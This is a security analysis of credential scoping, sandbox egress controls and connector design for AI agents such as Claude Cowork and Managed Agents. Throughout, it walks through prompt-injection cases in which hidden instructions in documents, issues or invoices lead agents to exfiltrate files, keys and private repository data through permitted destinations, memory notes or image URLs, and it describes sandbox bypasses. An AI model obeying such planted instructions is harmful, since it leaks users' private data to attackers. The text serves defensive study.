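Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a mailbox holds 20,000 messages and an attacker can read 50 a second. The whole mailbox takes 400 seconds, less than seven minutes. A token with four hours left would allow time for 720,000 messages, 36 times as many as there are. The following table changes one limit at a time:

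| Illustrative token | Reading rate | Most messages exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole mailbox, four hours left | 50 a second | 20,000 |
| Whole mailbox, five minutes left | 50 a second | 15,000 |
| Whole mailbox, four hours left | 1 a second | 14,400 |
| 300 supplier messages, four hours left | 50 a second | 300 |

An expiry of several hours does not protect this mailbox at all, and a five-minute expiry protects only a quarter of it. The narrower scope protects 98.5%, although an attacker can read the rest in six seconds. Revocation protects half the mailbox only if someone notices the theft and cancels the token within 200 seconds. Cowork's exported records arrive after the event, so revocation is more likely to stop slow misuse than a quick theft.

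Cowork's session token does not give direct access to a mailbox, because connector calls run on Anthropic's servers. Any access those servers grant the token's holder is limited to the token's session and short lifetime.

The formula holds only if the token cannot be used to get another one. If a thief can start new sessions with it, as in the early version of Managed Agents, the original expiry time no longer limits the damage. The formula also gives every message equal weight, but an attacker who can search will take the ten password-reset messages first. A token without send permission can't be used to send mail. If the token does permit sending, only the rate and the time limit how many messages an attacker can send, because there is no fixed stock of records to run out.

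### Misuse while the session is still running

Suppose malicious instructions in an invoice take control of the agent twenty seconds into the reconciliation. The agent already has a valid token and uses it from the expected sandbox. If the token is bound to a key, the agent can still get the required proofs signed. Fett and colleagues warn that DPoP's security is no longer guaranteed once an attacker can run code inside the client.

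A compromised agent can misuse a token even when the token is kept out of the sandbox. In Managed Agents, Anthropic uses a Git credential to set up the project and its connection, so the agent can upload code without handling the credential. The agent cannot steal the credential, but if it is compromised, it can still upload harmful code.

A narrow scope and a low rate limit help against this kind of misuse, and requiring a new approval for risky actions can also help. Anthropic lets organizations turn off the "always allow" option for cloud sessions, so every tool call that needs permission requires a new approval. This brings back approval fatigue.

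A user's approval protects more if the service enforces it. When a token already permits sending mail, a prompt in the app only pauses the agent's own software, and hostile code that can call the service directly can skip it. Kasselman and colleagues propose that the authorization server should record the user's confirmation before it grants access. Code that bypassed the app would then have no token for sending mail.

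The same proposal recommends transaction tokens, which cover a single operation with fixed details, such as one payment of a stated amount. Services pass these among themselves instead of the agent's broader access token, so a token copied from a log can't be used for a different payment. They protect less against a compromised agent, which can request a harmful transaction in the normal way.

### Tasks that keep renewing their tokens

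A task that runs overnight or every Monday outlasts a token that expires within hours, so the software has to get a new one. Kasselman and colleagues recommend renewing tokens automatically before they expire. A thief who copies one access token still loses access when that token expires, but an attacker who controls the software that renews tokens keeps receiving valid ones.

In the damage formula, T then becomes the time until someone stops the renewals. An attacker who reads one message a minute to avoid attention would get 240 messages from a single four-hour token. With renewals, the same attacker would read all 20,000 messages in the mailbox in just under 14 days.

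Before renewing a token, the server can check that the agent's software is unaltered and running in the expected environment. This would catch a modified program but not a prompt injection, which puts the hostile instruction in the conversation and leaves the program unchanged. For the invoice task, it would be more useful to check whether the user still wants the task to run and whether it still needs the mailbox.

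Anthropic lets organizations require an enrolled device and a recent sign-in for cloud sessions. Its documentation does not specify how recent the sign-in must be, or what happens when a scheduled task starts while the user is on holiday.

Tying a token to a session sets no fixed limit on the token's lifetime if the session can continue indefinitely. In Managed Agents, a session is a log of events that Anthropic stores outside the sandbox. If the agent loop crashes, a new one reads the log and continues from the last event. A restart can therefore restore the user's work along with hostile text that the agent had already read.

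### Instructions that outlive the token

Token expiry does not affect what the agent has saved to memory. Suppose that on Monday, malicious instructions in an invoice cause the agent to save a note saying that supplier statements must also go to an outside address. Monday's token expires that evening, but when the user starts a new session on Friday with a new token, the agent reads the note and follows it. Revoking Monday's token would not have prevented this, because the attacker did not need it.

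Anthropic expects this problem to grow as agents keep more from one session to the next. Hostile text can also remain in a document in the workspace folder. The company nearly spread such text by accident after its February phishing exercise, when the team shared the successful prompt on the company's internal Slack. Someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's own agents read Slack, so the team added a distinctive piece of text to the discussion to detect whether an agent had picked up the prompt, though this could not stop the agent from obeying it.

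Recording where each saved item came from would help more. An agent's software could then refuse to treat a note that came from a supplier's invoice as authorization to transfer files. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of tracking as a possible subject for a US government project.

Agents summarize, so a note may combine the user's wishes with a stranger's text. The agent may later trust that note because it appears to be its own work. Anthropic describes the same risk when one agent passes its findings to another. After an attack, the user therefore has to inspect the agent's memory, scheduled tasks and workspace as well as revoke its token. Giving each new session only the connectors it needs would also limit the damage from a note the user missed.

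### Whether an agent should have its own identity

The agent and the user are already partly separate, because the agent's token can be revoked without signing out the user. Anthropic asks whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of the user and inherit the user's permissions, and suggests the answer may be a mixture.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the same question. In a NIST concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how to identify agents, how users should delegate authority to them, and how to limit the effects of a successful prompt injection. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. According to the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST has released a summary of the responses and is still taking comments.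 The initial project focuses on agents inside organizations, and agents that individuals use may have to wait for a later phase.

The main argument for giving an agent its own identity is accountability. When an agent uses Alice's account, the mail service records that Alice deleted a message, whether she or the agent did it. NIST's *Back to the Future* argues that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, linked to the person or system that operates them. A service could then suspend Alice's agent without locking Alice out, and could block agents from some actions that it allows people to take.

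Kasselman and colleagues, who include staff from OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Okta, show how existing standards could support this. Each agent would have exactly one identifier. An access token would name the user the agent acts for and identify the agent as the client, and the service would have to consider both. The service could then limit the agent to actions that both the user's and the agent's permissions allow. For example, if Alice may read, send and delete mail, and her agent may read mail and write drafts, the agent could only read mail when working for her.

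This is still a proposal. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and has replaced it with its own version. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) also proposes independent identities for agents. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) focuses on agents acting for users, including evidence of the user's consent and delegation through several steps.

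The main objection is that an agent's identity doesn't show what it intends to do. A reader commenting on NIST's post points out that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. An agent that follows a hidden instruction still has the correct identifier, a valid token and the user's authorization. Its identity helps investigators afterwards and makes the agent easier to switch off, but doesn't prevent the first harmful action.

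Separate permissions can also create a new confused deputy problem. If a company gives an agent broad access of its own and lets many employees use it, an employee might obtain records through the agent that they could not open themselves. Requiring both the user's and the agent's permission would prevent this for a single record. Access is harder to check when the agent combines many sources, and Booth and colleagues ask how to decide whether a user may see the combined answer.

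An agent's identity is also hard to protect on a personal computer. Local agents often run under the user's account, where they can impersonate the user, and other programs in that account may be able to impersonate the agent. Armadin's attack on Windows ran hostile code inside a genuine Anthropic program, and similar code might be able to use an agent's credentials. Hardware that prevents a private key from being exported would stop an attacker from copying the identity, but not from using it through the compromised program.

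NIST also says that if consumers give an agent their password, a service may be unable to tell the agent from the person. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords with agents unless the secure method is also the easy one.

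## Data leaving through permitted network destinations

In addition to narrow tokens, which limit what a compromised agent can reach, network rules limit where it can send data it has already read. When Anthropic introduced Claude Code's sandbox, it argued that the sandbox needs both file and network limits, because an agent with an open network could send out the user's SSH keys, and one with open file access could escape the sandbox and then use the network freely.

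### What an egress proxy checks

Sandboxes often enforce their network rules with an egress proxy, a program that all outgoing traffic has to pass through. Code in the sandbox requests a connection to a named server, and the proxy opens it only if that name is on the egress allowlist.

Most web traffic is encrypted, so a simple proxy can read the server's name but not the request that follows. If the invoice program contacts a site that hosts code, the allowlist controls only the request's destination, not its account, its content, or an action such as downloading or publishing.

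Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* lists sixteen domains that Claude's sandbox may contact when network access is on. Two belong to Anthropic, and the others serve GitHub, Ubuntu and the registries for JavaScript, Python and Rust software. Claude needs these sites mainly for downloads, but GitHub and the main JavaScript registry also accept uploads from anyone with an account. An attacker could open an account on either and put its credentials in the hidden instructions. Anthropic does not say whether its proxy blocks uploads to these sites.

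Asking the user to approve each new domain has the same weakness. According to Anthropic, Claude Code asks the first time a sandboxed command needs a new domain. A user who recognizes the name and approves it also allows every function the site offers.

### The Files API case

Security researcher Johann Rehberger found this weakness in Anthropic's chat product before Cowork existed. Anthropic had recently given the code that Claude runs there network access, and in October 2025 Rehberger described the consequences in *Claude Pirate*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red. Code in the sandbox could contact Anthropic's own API, which includes a Files API that stores files for customers. Hidden instructions could make Claude collect the user's data and upload it to an attacker's Anthropic account.

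Claude resisted at first, but the attack worked once Rehberger mixed in harmless code, according to OODA Loop's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*. Anthropic initially dismissed his report but later accepted it as a reportable vulnerability. Users were advised to monitor Claude or disable the access, according to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*.

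Anthropic launched Cowork on 12 January 2026 with the same route open. Two days later, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated the attack on Cowork in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. Willison (2026), in a piece with the same title, called the attack a "creative workaround" for an allowlist that should have prevented this kind of theft.

In the demonstration, a user connected a folder of confidential property documents to Cowork. The user also uploaded a Word document disguised as a real estate analysis skill, in which the attacker had hidden instructions in tiny white text. When the user asked for an analysis, Claude followed the hidden instructions and uploaded a loan document to Anthropic's API with the attacker's key. Cowork never asked the user to approve the upload. The attacker could then open the document in their own account and ask Claude about its contents, which included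 financial figures and partial Social Security numbers.

PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, for this test. Claude Opus 4.5, which resists injection better, also leaked customer records in a separate test with a malicious software guide. PromptArmor reports no success rates, and later models resist injection even better, so the tests are weak evidence of how often such an attack would succeed today. In both tests, once the model followed the injected instructions, no other safeguard stopped the upload.

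PromptArmor published without waiting for a fix because Anthropic had already acknowledged the risk and told users to keep sensitive files away from Cowork, while encouraging them to let it organize their desktops. PromptArmor agreed with Willison that it is unfair to expect people who don't program to watch for suspicious actions. To catch this one, they would have had to expand a panel in the app and recognize one upload command.

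Anthropic acknowledged the problem and was updating the virtual machine to restrict file access, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*. In its May article, Anthropic presents the case as a risk it had missed and credits an unnamed third party. This understates what the company knew, since it had accepted Rehberger's report about the same route before launching Cowork. Its engineers now regard each allowlist entry as a "capability grant" that makes every function at that domain available to an attacker.

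### The repair and where it runs

The attacker's key was genuine, so Anthropic's server received a valid request to store a file in the attacker's account. Nothing in the request showed that the file came from someone else's computer. The egress proxy allowed the request because the server was on its list of permitted destinations.

Anthropic fixed this by adding a second proxy that intercepts traffic to its API, decrypts each request, inspects it and encrypts it again before passing it on. The proxy passes only requests that carry the session token issued to that virtual machine, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks headers (extra fields in a request) that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something on the sender's behalf. Code in the sandbox may still be able to upload a file, but only with the session's own token.

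Anthropic gives no date for the fix. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*, from March, already describes an intercepting proxy, so the token check may have been in place by then.

Anthropic says the proxy runs inside the virtual machine because a request's origin can be determined only there. The server can't distinguish a request from Cowork from one sent by any other program that uses the API. This is a good reason not to rely on the server. A proxy on the host, however, could also identify traffic from the guest and compare each request with the token that the app had issued. But it would have to decrypt and interpret hostile traffic with the user's rights, so a bug in it could endanger the user's files. Anthropic doesn't discuss running the proxy on the host.

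Where the proxy runs matters if an attacker gains root in the guest, as Accomplish AI did through a kernel flaw. An attacker with root can stop or alter a proxy there. An allowlist enforced on the host would survive, but it would still permit Anthropic's address, so the January upload would work again unless another check exists outside the guest. In the version that Accomplish AI tested, the attacker could have chosen any file the Mac user could open to upload. The researchers did not report trying this.

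Pluto Security, unlike Anthropic, places the intercepting proxy on the host. Its evidence is a reference to a Unix socket in the log of a service inside the guest. Unix sockets connect programs that share a kernel, so at least the first program to receive the traffic probably runs in the guest. This fits Anthropic's account better, although that program could relay the traffic to a proxy on the host.

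Companies on the Enterprise plan can add an account check that guest root cannot switch off. Pluto Security describes a feature called tenant restrictions, in which the company's own network proxy adds a header to requests for Anthropic's domains. The header lists the organizations whose accounts may be used, and Anthropic refuses requests from other accounts. Pluto recommends the feature to stop employees from switching to personal accounts, but it also covers API authentication, so it should reject an attacker's key, though Pluto reports no test of this. The feature requires a proxy that can decrypt the company's traffic, and it cannot cover a cloud sandbox, because the sandbox's traffic does not cross the company's network.

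### Inside the guest, on the host or outside the cloud sandbox

According to Pluto Security, the local design uses the intercepting proxy alongside the guest's system-call filter and an allowlist on the host. But Anthropic says the virtual machine "enforces its own network egress filtering", so it is unclear how much of the filtering the host does.

| Where the filter runs | Example | If an attacker gains root in the sandbox | Other weakness |
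| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inside the guest | Token check on requests to Anthropic's API | The attacker can disable it | Each protected service needs its own rule |
| On the host | Cowork's local allowlist, according to Pluto Security | It keeps working | Other software on the host may change its rules |
| Outside the cloud sandbox | Anthropic's mandatory proxy | It keeps working | The customer has to trust Anthropic's configuration |

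Armadin's attack on Windows showed that malware on the host could replace the allowlist for a command. Cloud sessions avoid this problem. Anthropic also runs the cloud proxy and can tell which sandbox each connection comes from, so the reason for putting the token check inside the local virtual machine does not apply to cloud sessions.

The cloud design is therefore the strongest of the three against an attacker with root in the guest. But an external proxy that checked only destinations would have let the January upload through, just as the local one did. Anthropic documents that its cloud proxy restricts destinations but doesn't say whether it also checks accounts, so outsiders can't tell from the documentation whether the same upload would fail in a cloud session.

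Even a check on destinations can fail. In Claude Code, the filter and the operating system read a specially formed hostname differently, so the filter approved a connection that went to an attacker's server. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, Anthropic dates the fix to 31 March 2026, while Aonan Guan, who reported the flaw, dates it to April.

### Functions that take another route

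An egress proxy can filter only the traffic that passes through it. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, the network permissions do not apply to web search, web fetch (which retrieves pages), MCP connections or Claude in Chrome (the extension that controls the user's browser).

Pluto Security warned that web search bypasses the egress controls entirely and advised companies to turn it off unless they need it. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* reports that several sources consider turning it off the most effective single control. That seems overstated for preventing leaks. A search query can contain confidential text, but it goes to the search provider, where an attacker normally cannot read it. Web search is more dangerous as a way for hostile text to reach the agent.

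Web fetch can leak data more directly, because a web address can carry data. If a compromised agent requests a page from an attacker's server and includes a customer's details in the address, the attacker receives them with the request. Anthropic says it limits web fetch to search results and addresses the user has shared. If the software enforces that limit, it should prevent the agent from fetching an address it composed itself.

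The sources disagree about whether the allowlist covers web fetch. Pluto Security tried to fetch a page from an unlisted domain, and the proxy blocked the request. The Cloud Security Alliance says web fetch bypasses the controls. Anthropic's documentation is also inconsistent. Its Team and Enterprise page and *Use Claude Cowork safely* say that web fetch runs on a server and that the network permissions do not apply, but its architecture overview says that local sessions fetch pages from the user's device and follow the organization's network settings.

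Some of this disagreement probably comes from differences between local and cloud sessions, and some from changes to the product. PromptArmor's *Implement Claude Cowork Securely* records a change on 29 May 2026 that let administrators use the allowlist to control which hosts the agent may fetch from when processing search results. An administrator can settle the question by asking Claude to fetch a harmless page from an unlisted site in each kind of session the company uses.

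The rules are clearer for Claude Desktop on third-party model providers. In Cowork sessions, the app fetches pages from the user's device and checks every address, including redirect targets, against the allowlist, according to Anthropic's *Web tools*. The model can supply only the address, not a message body or credentials. Web search is exempt from the allowlist. A plugin's command-line tool can also reach any host the plugin declares, even one that isn't on the administrator's list, so approving a plugin can widen network access.

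In that app's programming sessions, the same allowlist does not block web fetches to hosts outside the list. In auto mode, Claude Code makes these fetches without asking the user. On Windows, these sessions run shell commands without a sandbox, and the commands can reach any host the company's network allows.

Data can leave most freely through a browser. Cowork can use the browser built into the desktop app or the user's own Chrome, and either way the traffic leaves from the user's computer. Anthropic checks each browser action for safety and blocks certain high-risk sites, which is looser than an allowlist because it permits every site that isn't blocked. Pluto Security found that the default blocklist left out health portals, cloud administration pages, password managers and payroll systems. A compromised agent could also paste confidential text into a form on an ordinary website if the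 safety check missed the action.

Connectors don't depend on the sandbox's network access, so an agent allowed to send mail can email a file to a stranger. Other vendors make similar exceptions. For example, Cassidy, which also offers agents that run code, says its network settings don't control web search, web fetch or MCP connections. Its "None" setting still allows domains that an administrator adds, and only a separate setting turns internet access off.

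### What the other controls block, and what they cost

| Control | What it blocks | What remains possible | Work it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No network for sandboxed code | Direct uploads from the sandbox | Leaks through connectors and browsers | Installing software and fetching live data |
| Narrow destinations | Contact with unlisted servers | Misuse of any function at a listed server | Tasks that need another site |
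| Check on the account | Uploads to an attacker's account at that service | Harmful actions in the user's own account | Legitimate use of a second account |
| Check on the action | Ordinary uploads | Data hidden in the addresses of downloads | Publishing code or submitting forms |
| Content inspection | Secrets in a recognizable form | Encoded or encrypted data | Programs that reject an intercepting proxy |

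Turning the network off gives the strongest protection for the least effort. Anthropic says this eliminates the risk of sandboxed code leaking data "entirely", but adds that MCP connections still work. The invoice task would be little affected, since Claude can total the invoices with pre-installed software and read the mailbox through a connector. Other tasks would be affected more. Geordie AI's *Six Practical Security and Governance Steps for Adopting Claude Cowork* gives the example of an agent that needs a library for PDFs or charts and can no longer install it.

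The setting also has to work as labeled. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Code's sandbox once allowed all outgoing traffic when it was set to block all of it. The flaw lasted from the sandbox's general release on 20 October 2025 until 26 November. In cloud sessions, the agent loop runs inside the sandbox, so it must still communicate with the model when the network is off. Anthropic doesn't document which requests that connection accepts.

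If a task needs packages, an administrator can permit only the relevant sources. GitHub's *Network Permissions* groups the destinations for its automated agents by programming language, so a Python task can run without access to the JavaScript registry. This reduces the number of functions an attacker can use, but each remaining domain may still accept any account. Anthropic's documentation for third-party deployments now warns administrators that code in the sandbox can use any account's credentials at a host that many organizations share, such as a cloud provider's API. Administrators of these deployments must also add Anthropic's API address themselves if the agent's commands need it, whereas earlier versions of the app added some such hosts automatically.

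Account checks work well for destinations that have to stay open. The token check would have stopped the January attack without cutting Cowork off from Anthropic. But someone has to write a rule for every service, because a rule for Anthropic's API doesn't stop the agent from uploading the same file to GitHub.

A proxy that decrypts requests can also permit only downloads. This stops ordinary uploads, but an attacker can still split a file into pieces and put each piece in the web address of a download request. If each address carried 1,000 characters, a customer list of 20,000 characters would take 20 requests to a server that the attacker could monitor. The method is much less useful if every permitted server belongs to someone else, because the attacker would need access to that server's records.

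Content inspection is the least dependable of these controls against a deliberate attack. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the prompt told Claude to encode the credentials before sending them, which would defeat a filter that looks for their usual form. None of these sources gives a detection rate. Inspection can still catch careless leaks, such as a program sending a configuration file that contains a password.

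Companies also have a new way to see which program made a transfer from a local session. Anthropic's Team and Enterprise page describes a beta feature for macOS and Windows that runs a company's own endpoint detection sensor inside the virtual machine. The architecture overview still says such tools cannot inspect activity there, so it seems out of date on this point. The feature does not cover cloud sessions, and an attacker with guest root might be able to disable the sensor.

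### Network defaults by plan

Cowork follows the network setting for Claude's code execution. Anthropic's current pages give these defaults:

| Plan or edition | Default network access for sandboxed code |
| --- | --- |
| Free (chat only), Pro, Max and Ultra | On, for approved package sources |
| Team | Probably on, for package managers only |
| Enterprise | Off for new organizations |
| Claude Desktop on third-party model providers | Cowork reaches no hosts except those that plugins declare |

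The Team entry is uncertain because Anthropic's page on creating files contradicts itself. It says in one place that network access is off by default on Team plans, and in another that it is on for package managers only. Geordie AI also reports the package-manager setting as the default, as does the page's list of settings. Anthropic's "package managers" category is broad and includes GitHub.

Turning off network access for code does not turn off the built-in browser. The browser is on by default for Team and Enterprise plans unless the organization has enabled the HIPAA configuration for US health data. An Enterprise administrator who sees that network access for code is off could easily assume that Claude cannot send data to a website.

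Changes to the network setting apply only to sessions that start afterwards. If a company discovers a leak and removes the destination from its allowlist, a session already running can keep sending data there until someone stops it.

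## Connector credentials kept on the server, and how a compromised agent can still use them

Connector calls do not go through the sandbox's network filter, and in a cloud session their credentials never enter the sandbox. An attacker who takes over the sandbox therefore cannot copy the credentials, but a compromised agent can still use them through the connector.

### How a user grants access

Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing*, part of its documentation for connector developers, covers what happens when a user connects a service such as the mailbox in the invoice task:

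1. Claude contacts the connector's MCP server without a token. The server refuses and points to the authorization server, which signs users in and issues tokens.
2. Claude sends the user's browser to the authorization server, along with a list of the scopes it wants.
3. The user signs in and sees a consent screen. If they agree, the authorization server sends the browser back to an address at claude.ai with a one-time code.
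4. Claude exchanges the code for an access token and, if the service offers one, a refresh token.

A protection called PKCE prevents an attacker who intercepts the code in step 3 from using it. Claude generates a secret before step 2 and at first sends only a hash of it. The authorization server releases the tokens only to a program that can then produce the secret itself.

The connector's developer has more influence than the user over how much access Claude requests. If the MCP server lists the scopes it needs when it refuses the first request, Claude asks for those. Otherwise, Claude asks for every scope the server advertises. A user who only wants Claude to read invoices may therefore see a consent screen that also covers sending mail. Many services make the user accept or refuse the whole list.

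Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps and Cowork all use the same return address at claude.ai, so the code arrives at Anthropic's servers even when the user starts in the desktop app. Claude Code instead runs the exchange on the user's own computer.

Anthropic tells developers that every connection requires the user's consent. But *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a feature that lets an administrator authorize a connector once for a whole organization, so that employees find it connected when they first log in. This saves work, but an employee's agent may then be able to reach services the employee never chose to connect.

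### One call through the vault and the proxy

Anthropic has published the most detail about Managed Agents. There, a request to search the mailbox for a supplier's messages takes this path:

1. The model writes the request, and the agent loop sends it to a dedicated proxy with a token associated with the session.
2. The proxy uses that token to find the right credential in a vault, an encrypted store outside the sandbox.
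3. The proxy calls the mail service with the credential.
4. The mail service returns the messages, which the agent loop adds to the conversation.

The agent loop handles the request and the result but never the credential. According to Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026), the proxy decrypts a credential only when a call needs it, and the vault releases it only in response to a signed request. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* adds that Anthropic can renew an expired access token if the customer has stored a refresh token.

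*How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, an independent review by the blogger hi120ki, notes that a session looks up its credentials again as it runs, so if an administrator replaces a credential, the session uses the new one without a restart. This is convenient for maintenance, but it means that replacing a credential doesn't shut out a compromised agent. To do that, the administrator has to stop the session or remove its access to the vault.

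In Cowork's documentation, Anthropic states that connector tokens stay out of the cloud sandbox, but it doesn't mention a vault or a proxy or explain how its servers match a call to a session. Cowork may well use a design similar to that of Managed Agents, but the two products don't share everything. For some connectors, Anthropic holds a separate set of client credentials for Managed Agents.

Managed Agents also runs the agent loop outside the sandbox, whereas Cowork's cloud sessions run it inside. An attacker who took over a Cowork sandbox might therefore be able to request connector calls directly, without going through the model, and so bypass any approval check that only the loop performs. A check on Anthropic's servers would still work. Anthropic does not document which checks run in the loop and which run on its servers.

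Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) recommends that MCP servers that communicate directly with the agent on the same computer take credentials from their local environment. Those credentials are on the user's device, so Anthropic's statement about server-side connectors doesn't cover them.

### The model, the agent loop and the sandbox

Makers describe this protection in several ways that sound alike. They may claim that the credential never reaches the model, that it never reaches the harness (Anthropic's word for the agent loop), or that it never enters the sandbox.

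The claim that the model never sees the credential guarantees the least, because a credential can be absent from the conversation and still be somewhere the model could read with one command, as in the early version of Managed Agents. If the agent loop never holds the credential, a bug or a careless log entry in the loop can't expose it. If the credential never enters the sandbox, code running there can't read it, whatever the model does.

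In its engineering article on Managed Agents, Anthropic explains that it uses a repository's access token to copy the code into the sandbox at startup, then wires the token "into the local git remote", the setting that specifies where Git uploads and downloads code. The agent can then use Git without handling the token itself.

The blogger hi120ki takes this to mean that the Git remote contains the token. If so, the token would normally be in a settings file inside the sandbox, where hostile code could read it. The statement that the agent never handles the token would still be true, since Git handles it. But the same article also says that Anthropic made tokens unreachable from the sandbox, which would be false if the token were in that file.

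*Managed Agents*, a developer reference that appears to be a copy of Anthropic's own, describes a safer design in which the token is never placed in the container. Git requests go from the sandbox to a proxy on Anthropic's side, which adds the token. Anthropic describes the same approach for Claude Code's cloud sessions. Either Anthropic changed the design or the article's wording was imprecise.

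Other vendors add credentials at the network boundary too. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, the firewall around Vercel's sandboxes does this for agents that run there. Schmid (2026) explains in *Building Managed Agents That Use GitHub Without Exposing Your Token* that the sandbox in Google's Gemini Managed Agents holds a dummy token that satisfies GitHub's command-line tool, and a proxy replaces it with the real one. Anthropic's vaults can use placeholders in the same way.

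| Arrangement | Can the model see the credential? | Can the agent loop? | Does it enter the sandbox? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early Managed Agents | Yes, if it looks | Yes, they shared a container | Yes |
| Managed Agents vault for MCP tools | No | No | No |
| Git, as hi120ki reads the engineering article | Yes, if it looks | Not documented | Yes |
| Git through Anthropic's proxy | No | Not documented | No |
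| Gemini Managed Agents | Only a dummy token | Not documented | Only a dummy token |
| Connectors in Cowork's cloud sessions | No | No, because the loop runs in the sandbox | No |

A placeholder is safe only if the proxy replaces it with the real token solely in requests to the right destination. Otherwise, hostile code could put the placeholder in a request to an attacker's server, and the proxy would deliver the token there. OpenAI guards against this in its vaults by tying each credential to the address of one MCP server. Anthropic says that the proxy in another of its designs, which lets people give Claude work in a shared channel, blocks any request that matches no rule. The service that receives the token must also leave it out of its reply, because the reply goes back into the sandbox.

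### Why keeping the credential out does not contain the agent

If the proxy works as described, a compromised agent can't steal a connector credential from the sandbox, because the credential never enters it. This isn't enough to contain the agent, because the proxy is designed to let it use the credential without holding it.

The difference between stealing a credential and using it can be written in terms of sets. Let S be the actions that the service permits with the credential, T the actions for which the connector offers a tool, and P the actions that the approval settings let through. Then:

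- Someone who steals the credential can perform every action in S.
- A compromised agent that goes through the proxy can perform only the actions in S ∩ T ∩ P, which are those that belong to all three sets.

Suppose a mail credential permits searching, reading, drafting, sending, deleting and changing the forwarding rules. The connector has tools for the first four, and the user has blocked sending. Someone who stole the credential could do all six, whereas a compromised agent could only search, read and draft.

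The vault helps because a thief could use a stolen credential from another computer, after the session had ended and as fast as the service allowed. Calls through the proxy stop when the session ends, and the company running the proxy can log them or slow them down. The credential itself is still at risk in the provider's store.

But an agent that can only search and read can still leak the whole mailbox if it has any other way to send text out. The vault protects the credential for the mailbox, but not any credentials in the emails themselves, such as passwords that colleagues have sent each other or password reset links.

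### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells what Hardy calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics about its own use, so the company had given it permission to write to any file in the compiler's home directory.

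The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The customer wasn't allowed to change that file, but the compiler was, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the records.

Hardy blames the compiler's having authority from two sources, the customer and its own license, with no way to specify which to use for a particular file. He doesn't blame a missing check on file names or the code that wrote the output, which had been correct until someone gave the compiler its extra permission.

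Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. The rules for opening a file kept growing and at one point contained fourteen logical "ands" and "ors". Hardy's preferred solution was the capability, a reference that identifies one thing and carries the permission to use it. The customer would hand over a capability for their own output file instead of its name. They would have no capability for the billing file, so they couldn't direct the compiler to it.

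In the invoice task, the agent is the deputy. If it follows a malicious instruction in an invoice, the mail service and the proxy receive a valid request from the right session, just as Tymshare's operating system received a valid request from the compiler.

A language model makes the confusion harder to fix. Hardy's compiler had separate pieces of code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A model receives the user's request and the supplier's invoice as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably identify which of them led to a particular action.

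Capabilities would still help if software outside the model issued them. For the reconciliation, the session could receive one reference for messages from the twelve suppliers and another for a single new spreadsheet. An instruction to search the payroll messages would then fail because the session held no reference to them. A hostile invoice could still make the agent write false totals in the spreadsheet, because the task needs that reference.

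People can also misuse shared credentials without prompt injection. In Managed Agents, hi120ki found that anyone with API access to a workspace can start a session with any credential stored there, and Anthropic's console displays a warning about this. For example, one user could choose another's vault and read that person's Notion documents through an agent. The reviewer found no built-in safeguard and recommends letting only administrators use the console while employees register their credentials through a separate page. Cowork is organized around individual accounts, and Anthropic says it ties each stored record to an organization and an account, so this problem may not arise there.

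### A stranger's bug report and the user's private code

Researchers have demonstrated attacks through connectors on several products. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) showed one on Claude Desktop, which the researchers had connected to a GitHub account that owned one public and several private repositories (stored software projects). Anyone can file an issue, a message reporting a bug or asking for a change, on a public repository. The researchers filed one with a hidden purpose and then, as the user, asked Claude to look at the open issues.

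Claude Opus 4 read the hostile issue, collected information from the private repositories and published it in a proposed change to the public repository. The leaked details included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. The researchers had set up the repositories for the test.

heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could read the private repositories because it worked with the user's account. Nobody exploited a bug in the connector. The data left through GitHub itself, so an egress allowlist would not have stopped it.

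Claude Desktop asks by default before each tool call. Invariant Labs believes that many users choose "always allow" and stop watching, but gives no figures. It reports only one successful demonstration, which shows that the attack was possible but not how often it would work. Newer Claude models resist injection better than the model it tested.

Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub can't solve the problem alone by changing its server. That seems right, because GitHub receives an ordinary request from an authorized account, but GitHub can offer tokens that cover fewer repositories, which would limit what a compromised agent could leak. In *Exfil through an approved tool*, a personal write-up, Arora reports finding no official response from GitHub.

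### Documents and mail connected to ChatGPT

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* (summer 2025) describes an attack on ChatGPT's connectors. The user uploaded a document containing invisible instructions and asked for a summary. ChatGPT instead searched the user's connected Google Drive for API keys and put the ones it found into the address of an image. When the app displayed the image, the user's computer requested that address, sending the keys with the request.

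OpenAI had anticipated leaks through images, and its software checked each image's address before displaying it. The check blocked the researchers' first attempt, so they used a large cloud storage service that the check accepted and where they could see requests for their own files. The same weakness, approving a destination that many customers share, let an attacker's account receive files through Anthropic's API. Zenity Labs does not report a fix.

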